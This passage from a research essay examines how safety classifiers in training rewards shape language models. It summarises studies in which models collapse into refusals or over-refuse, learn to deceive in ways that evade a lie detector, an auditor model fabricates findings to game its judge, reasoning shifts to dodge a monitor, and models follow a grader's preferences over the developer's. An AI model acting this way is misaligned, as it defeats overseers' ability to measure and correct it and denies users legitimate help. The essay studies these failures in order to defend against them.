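The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains a direct test of the "not flagged" reward. Alibaba's Qwen team built a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. They used it to train Qwen3-4B, a language model that can answer with or without visible reasoning. In the *guard-only* condition, the model earned 1 if the guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Controversial answers therefore earned 0, which provides the kind of margin described earlier if the deployed filter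 blocks only unsafe text.

The *hybrid* condition added a reward model for helpfulness. If *h* is its score, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe answer can earn at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can earn at most −5. The best result is a safe answer that isn't a refusal, which is also the aim of Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards on acceptable requests and of OpenAI's safe-completions.

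The team trained only on harmful prompts, some of them written as jailbreaks. Before training, they generated eight answers to each prompt and removed the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, to avoid tied groups. This left about 13,700 examples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

They tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Two other models, the much larger Qwen3-235B and the guard model WildGuard, judged safety so that the tested models would not score well by exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors. The remaining columns in the table cover refusals, general conversation (Arena-Hard), mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and science questions (GPQA). All figures are percentages.

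| Version | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| No reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
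| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward produced almost perfect safety by making the model refuse. Nothing in that reward discourages refusal, which is the most reliable way to avoid a flag. A plain refusal is far from the threshold, so this isn't the crowding that Ball and Haupt describe. Crowding is more likely when another part of the reward, such as helpfulness, lowers the reward for refusing.

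The damage mostly did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. The guard-only model did slightly better at mathematics than the original, and its conversation score fell by only one or two points. A developer who checked only safety and general ability could have missed a refusal rate above 95%.

Under the hybrid reward, refusals fell slightly below their original level, and WildGuard's safety figure still exceeded 97%. The Qwen3-235B judge, however, rated about one answer in seven unsafe without reasoning and one in six with it. The two judges' safety figures had also differed by 15 to 17 points for the original model, so the gap doesn't prove that training exploited weaknesses common to guard models. The model also lost some ability, with its science score with reasoning falling from 55.9% to 51.2%.

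Ball and Haupt's larger models didn't collapse into refusals under a classifier-only reward, but Qwen3-4B did. One likely reason is the choice of prompts. Ordinary instructions made up 38% of Ball and Haupt's training data. Normal answers to these are already clearly safe, so all the answers in a group earn about the same reward, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original, helpful behaviour. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, so refusals could spread with no ordinary prompts to counter them. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in their models, algorithms and reward formulas.

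### Keeping refusals in check

More recent methods nearly always pair the safety score with another reward. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) penalises a model according to a probe that detects harmful intent in its internal activity, and the penalty grows with every further harmful token. Because an empty answer would avoid the penalty completely, the method adds the score of a general reward model, which rewards complete and coherent text.

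*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward for the final answer is one minus the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives it in any category. On harmless prompts, a reward model and a language-model judge grade helpfulness, and the classifier isn't used. Training on both kinds of prompt is meant to keep the policy from refusing everything.

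They also reward the policy for harmful reasoning before a safe answer, up to a harm score of 0.3. They argue that a model which considers the dangerous reading of an ambiguous request can better tell whether the request is harmless. When every token received the sum of both rewards, the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards solved this problem. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested.

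Guard rewards can also stop providing a signal before the policy is safe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the answers within a group become more alike during training, so they can all get the same score even when every one is unsafe. The paper's remedy includes training on a safe reference answer when this happens. In tests on four models, the full method reduced safety errors by up to 33% while keeping over-refusal low.

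Even a reward that penalises over-refusal may not prevent it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes safety training in which a language-model judge passed the model for answering harmless requests and failed it for refusing them, and did the opposite for harmful requests. During this stage, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its answer rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The training data contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which probably contributed.

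Reflection recovered most of the loss in a later stage, in which the final model learned from both this safety-trained model and another trained for general ability. The final model answered harmless requests 9.9% more often and refused harmful ones 4.4% less often. In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing the safety-trained model from 100 to 501 billion parameters also cut over-refusal by 48.7%, but the larger model handled harmful requests correctly 3.1% less often.

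## Reward hacking when the filter makes mistakes

When a classifier's verdict affects the reward, a violation it misses usually gets a higher reward than one it catches, so training increases the share of violations that the classifier misses. The developer may not notice, because the share of outputs it flags falls at the same time.

### How training wears down a classifier's accuracy

A classifier's *catch rate* is the share of violations that it flags. A developer normally measures it on a fixed set of labelled texts, so the figure describes violations like the ones in that set. Training changes which violations the policy writes. For one caught violation and one missed violation, the optimal-policy formula from the worked example gives

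$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{caught})}{\pi^*(\text{missed})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{caught})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{missed})}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

where Δ is how much more the missed violation earns.

In the example with four outputs, the classifier caught 49 of every 50 violations (98%) before training. Scoring blocked text made Δ equal to 0.8. With β at 0.2, that divides the odds that a violation is caught by about 55, so the classifier catches only 47% of the trained policy's violations. Adding the intervention penalty of 0.5 raises Δ to 1.3, which divides the original odds by about 665 and lowers the catch rate to 7%. The penalty reduces the total number of violations, but 93% of those that remain get through. The classifier hasn't changed, and it would still catch 98% of the violations in the old test set.

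False alarms also make the rate of flagged outputs harder to interpret. If the classifier wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless answer, training makes that kind of answer rarer. A drop in flagged outputs from 10% to 1% can therefore mean that the policy commits fewer violations, that the classifier misses more of them, or that the policy has stopped giving some harmless answers.

Running the filter only after training avoids most of this problem. If the reward model scores caught and missed violations alike, Δ is zero and the catch rate stays at 98%, however many violations the policy writes. The catch rate can still fall if the reward model penalises violations but overlooks some of the same ones the filter does.

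Some pressure toward violations that the filter misses returns if the developer uses the filter's verdicts to choose between finished models. Suppose model A writes violations for 4% of test prompts and the filter catches 90% of them, while model B writes violations for 6% and the filter catches half. The filter flags 3.6% of A's answers and 3.0% of B's, so B looks safer. But 3.0% of B's answers are violations that reach users, compared with 0.4% of A's.

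This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. Picking the best of ten independently trained candidates can make a given kind of model at most ten times as likely to be released, whereas the intervention penalty shifted the odds by a factor of 665. But the effect can build up if each release starts from the previously selected model, or if the developer also uses the filter's verdicts to choose training data and settings. The test can also give misleading results. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

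### A learned blocker in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. They defined one catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

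For about four and a half hours, a human watched the agent play, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over the human's role for another 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting false alarms in return. The Blocker is a learned shield combined with an intervention penalty.

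It worked completely in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the first version tested in detail failed. The death rate was very low early in training, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight, 0.005 deaths per frame, because the agent had found a kind of death that the Blocker didn't recognise. An earlier version had also failed, on different inputs.

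The reward helps explain why this happened in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment on the first level let the agent repeat part of it, which earned more points than going on to the second. The agent therefore gained points from any death the Blocker missed, and it eventually found one through random exploration. In *Pong*, by contrast, the forbidden zone had no special value in the ordinary game, and the catastrophe was much easier to recognise. The *Pong* Blocker even stopped an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the zone.

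Saunders and colleagues point out that a blocker's task differs from standard classification because the situations it has to classify change as the agent learns. Testing it on held-out examples from the period of human oversight therefore couldn't show how well it would work millions of frames later.

They then looked for mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames they had used to train the failed Blocker. After 20 minutes of corrections and a new round of training, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, still above their goal of zero.

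Agents that received large penalties but weren't blocked did worse, and never completely stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games. Further tests in *Pong* suggested that once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty and gradually forgot to avoid the zone. So even an accurate penalty may not make a policy safe enough to run without its filter while training continues.

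### Training a language model with a lie detector

The most informative experiment on language models concerns honesty. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information, which leaves little room for dispute about the labels.

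They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. The detector is a simple statistical model that reads a language model's internal activity. Its verdicts then helped to label the rest of the data:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

These values represent human reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless an alarm makes them look more closely. With these rewards, a reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A content filter has the same structure when the reward model would give a harmful answer a high score and only the classifier prevents it from getting that score.

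The policy was mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version was trained with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the labels. The other was trained with *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the policy doesn't generate answers during training. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

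| Algorithm | Detector's catch rate | KL weight β | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 70% | below 0.05 | about 90%, nearly all undetected |
| GRPO | about 70% | increasing | falls towards zero |
| DPO | 82% | little effect | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic catch rates.

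A little arithmetic shows that the GRPO policies must have adapted to the detector. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, a lie told without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

This is less than the 1 point for a truthful answer whenever *p* is above one third. At a catch rate of 57%, such a lie would earn only about 0.3, so a policy that couldn't tell which lies would pass should have become honest. Yet 93% of the policy's answers were lies, and the GRPO policies evaded their training detector with very high probability. The result of training therefore depends less on the average reward for a violation than on whether the policy can find the violations that pass the filter and earn more than compliance.

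Cundy and Gleave explain the difference between the algorithms in a similar way. GRPO gets direct feedback on which of the policy's own answers score well, while DPO trains on only one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it hard to learn which features of an answer get past the detector. DPO's deception rate was closer to the rate expected if it had only learned how often the labels preferred lies.

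The detector read the activity of the original model, even when it judged answers from the trained policy, so training could change only the text, not the internal signals the detector relied on. The setup is therefore closer to a separate moderation classifier than to a monitor that reads the policy's own activity, such as the probes in the programming experiments on penalties and screening.

The learned reward model also affected the outcome. With a catch rate of about 90%, changing β made much less difference, and Cundy and Gleave attribute the honest behaviour to a reward model that hadn't learned from the few undetected lies in its data. When they replaced it with a more powerful one, the policies generally became more deceptive at the same catch rate. The new model learned the detector's mistakes more accurately, so it didn't improve training as a better reward model normally would.

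Models have also learned to exploit other kinds of automated judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it with a score for how concerning its findings were, and then with a pass or fail for finding a planted behaviour. It learned to exploit both rewards, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false accusations rare. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model using a monitor of its written reasoning, and the reasoning changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

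### Learning to please the grader

A policy can exploit a classifier without any concept of a classifier, as the *Road Runner* agent did. A language model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a model may consider cheating on a test but decide against it because a grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and it does what the developer wants only as long as it expects cheating to be caught.

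Good behaviour therefore can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which imply that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

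$$R(\text{grader for, developer against}) - R(\text{grader against, developer for})$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preferences over the developer's. The documents have to include both sets of preferences, because otherwise a model that learns the grader's may infer that the developer shares them. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

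They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one programming task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with its supervisor or break it to finish the job.

| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
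| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Across 14 programming tests that used neutral style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training progressed. Its preferences between the other authorities changed little. The trend's strength varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that unnoticed differences between the documents favoured one authority.

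The finding may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, using published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. The work was a training course project, and it doesn't establish whether the difference comes from the models, their training or the details of the test.

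The variety of training tasks could be one factor. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that score well without such reasoning. A habit that suits one task is reinforced only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore overtake such habits even if it starts out very rare, provided training is diverse enough.

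Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against real reinforcement learning runs. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

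None of these experiments included a content filter. But a developer who runs the same filter on every prompt makes it a source of reward across otherwise varied tasks, so by the same logic training might favour a general habit of satisfying the filter. Højmark and colleagues also count monitors used in deployment as graders. If a policy has learned only to exploit a particular classifier's blind spot, replacing the classifier should expose the problem. A policy that has learned to satisfy whatever is checking it may also behave well under the new classifier, but badly where it believes that nothing is checking.

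### What else changes when training rewards hacks

Rewarding a missed violation can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the filter. Højmark and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests, the shift was 86 points. Højmark and colleagues measured the shift on different tests from the ones the models had learned to cheat on.

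Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those used in training. They suggest that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. If this carries over to moderation, a classifier that misses a few violations could do more damage than the violations themselves, because the policy might learn to follow rules only when they are enforced. No published experiment has tested this with a content filter.

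One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues propose in *Inoculation Prompting* for cases where better oversight is too expensive or impossible. The developer explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then removes the request after training. A model that cheats because the prompt contains that request is following instructions, so training does less to teach it to cheat unprompted.

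Anthropic's page on the method cites related work in which the technique prevented misbehaviour from spreading to other situations and reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The page also notes that it can be hard to tell in advance which prompt will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. According to Højmark and colleagues, the method only partly solves the problem and can have unwanted effects on other behaviour.

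Inoculation also does not correct the classifier's mistakes. At best, it limits what the policy learns from them, and the developer still needs a way to catch the violations.

### Accurate detectors and a strong KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave provide the best evidence that a classifier in the reward loop can produce the intended behaviour. They recommend a catch rate above 90%, strong regularisation towards a trusted and honest reference model, and algorithms that explore less.

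A developer can raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms. In the experiment, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gave a catch rate of about 68%, and a rate of 1% gave about 91%. That small change moved the detector from the range where GRPO could produce mostly lying models to the range where it produced mostly honest ones. False alarms did little harm there because a careful reviewer would recognise the flagged answer as truthful. They do more harm when a content filter automatically penalises every flagged answer without such a review.

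Moderation classifiers may also be less accurate to begin with. The filter in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues missed about two thirds of the harmful responses. Those responses came from well-trained models, so they were probably harder to recognise than average violations, and the tipping point of about 70% depends on the dataset and the rewards. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an ordinary filter is accurate enough to train against.

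With the detector that caught about 70% of lies, most answers were deceptive when the KL penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05. *DeepSeekMath* used a value in this range, though values of β aren't strictly comparable between setups. If the reference model already writes violations that the filter misses, a strong KL penalty preserves them.

It is also unclear how these results will change with more capable models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They expect detectors that read internal activity to become more accurate in larger models, but they also expect those models to learn a detector's mistakes from fewer examples. Because undetected lies still receive the highest reward in their setup, training can produce an honest policy only if it does not reach the highest-reward policy.

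### Retraining on fresh outputs

A developer can also keep updating the classifier on the policy's current outputs. Saunders and colleagues suggest repeated periods of human oversight to do this, but they didn't test them. They repaired the *Road Runner* Blocker by correcting old labels rather than adding new ones, so their result supports cleaning data more than collecting fresh data. In robotics, FAITH kept a simulated car safe by training the filter alongside the policy, but the car had less to gain from finding a gap in the filter because of its task.

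The cost of fresh labels depends on how rare the violations are. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where *t* is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

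The formula gives a shorter review time for violations that training has made common. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds per answer and the classifier needs 120 examples of a violation it currently misses. If one passed answer in 12 contains that violation, about the rate among non-refusals in the worked example, the review takes 12 hours. If the rate is one in 1,000, it takes 1,000 hours. Reviewing passed answers during training is therefore a practical way to find mistakes that the policy has already started to exploit, but not mistakes it might exploit later.

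Retraining the classifier removes the reward for one kind of missed violation, but training then begins to favour whatever the updated classifier misses. Whether a few rounds of retraining are enough depends on how many kinds of violation the classifier still misses and how easily the policy can find them. No published experiment has measured this for a moderation filter in a language model's reward loop.

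### A second classifier for measurement

Cundy and Gleave also recommend a separate monitor, kept out of the labelling process, to check whether the policy has adapted to the first. They didn't test this either. Because the second monitor never affects the reward, training doesn't directly push the policy to evade it, so its catch rate should fall less than the first's.

A second classifier is most useful on outputs that the first one passes. Suppose it catches only 30% of the violations that the first one misses, because the two learned from similar data. In the worked example, it would flag 0.6% of the passed outputs before training and 2.4% after training on blocked text. Both figures are far below the true violation rates, but the fourfold rise would still be a warning sign. The second classifier's total number of flags across all outputs would be less useful, because it would fall as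 the obvious violations disappeared.

Published evaluations already do something similar. An outside judge can reveal a problem, but when judges disagree, as the Qwen team's two did, the developer still has to find out which is right.

A developer can easily lose this separation by using the second classifier to choose between snapshots, tune the intervention penalty or decide when to stop training, because its mistakes then influence the final policy too. The developer can instead use one classifier for these choices and keep another for the final measurement. This doesn't solve the problem of a reward-seeking policy, which might behave well on any test it recognises.

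For that reason, developers also need some human labels from ordinary use. Reviewers can read a random sample of the outputs that the filter passed, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on either classifier. If they read 300 and find no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 and find none.
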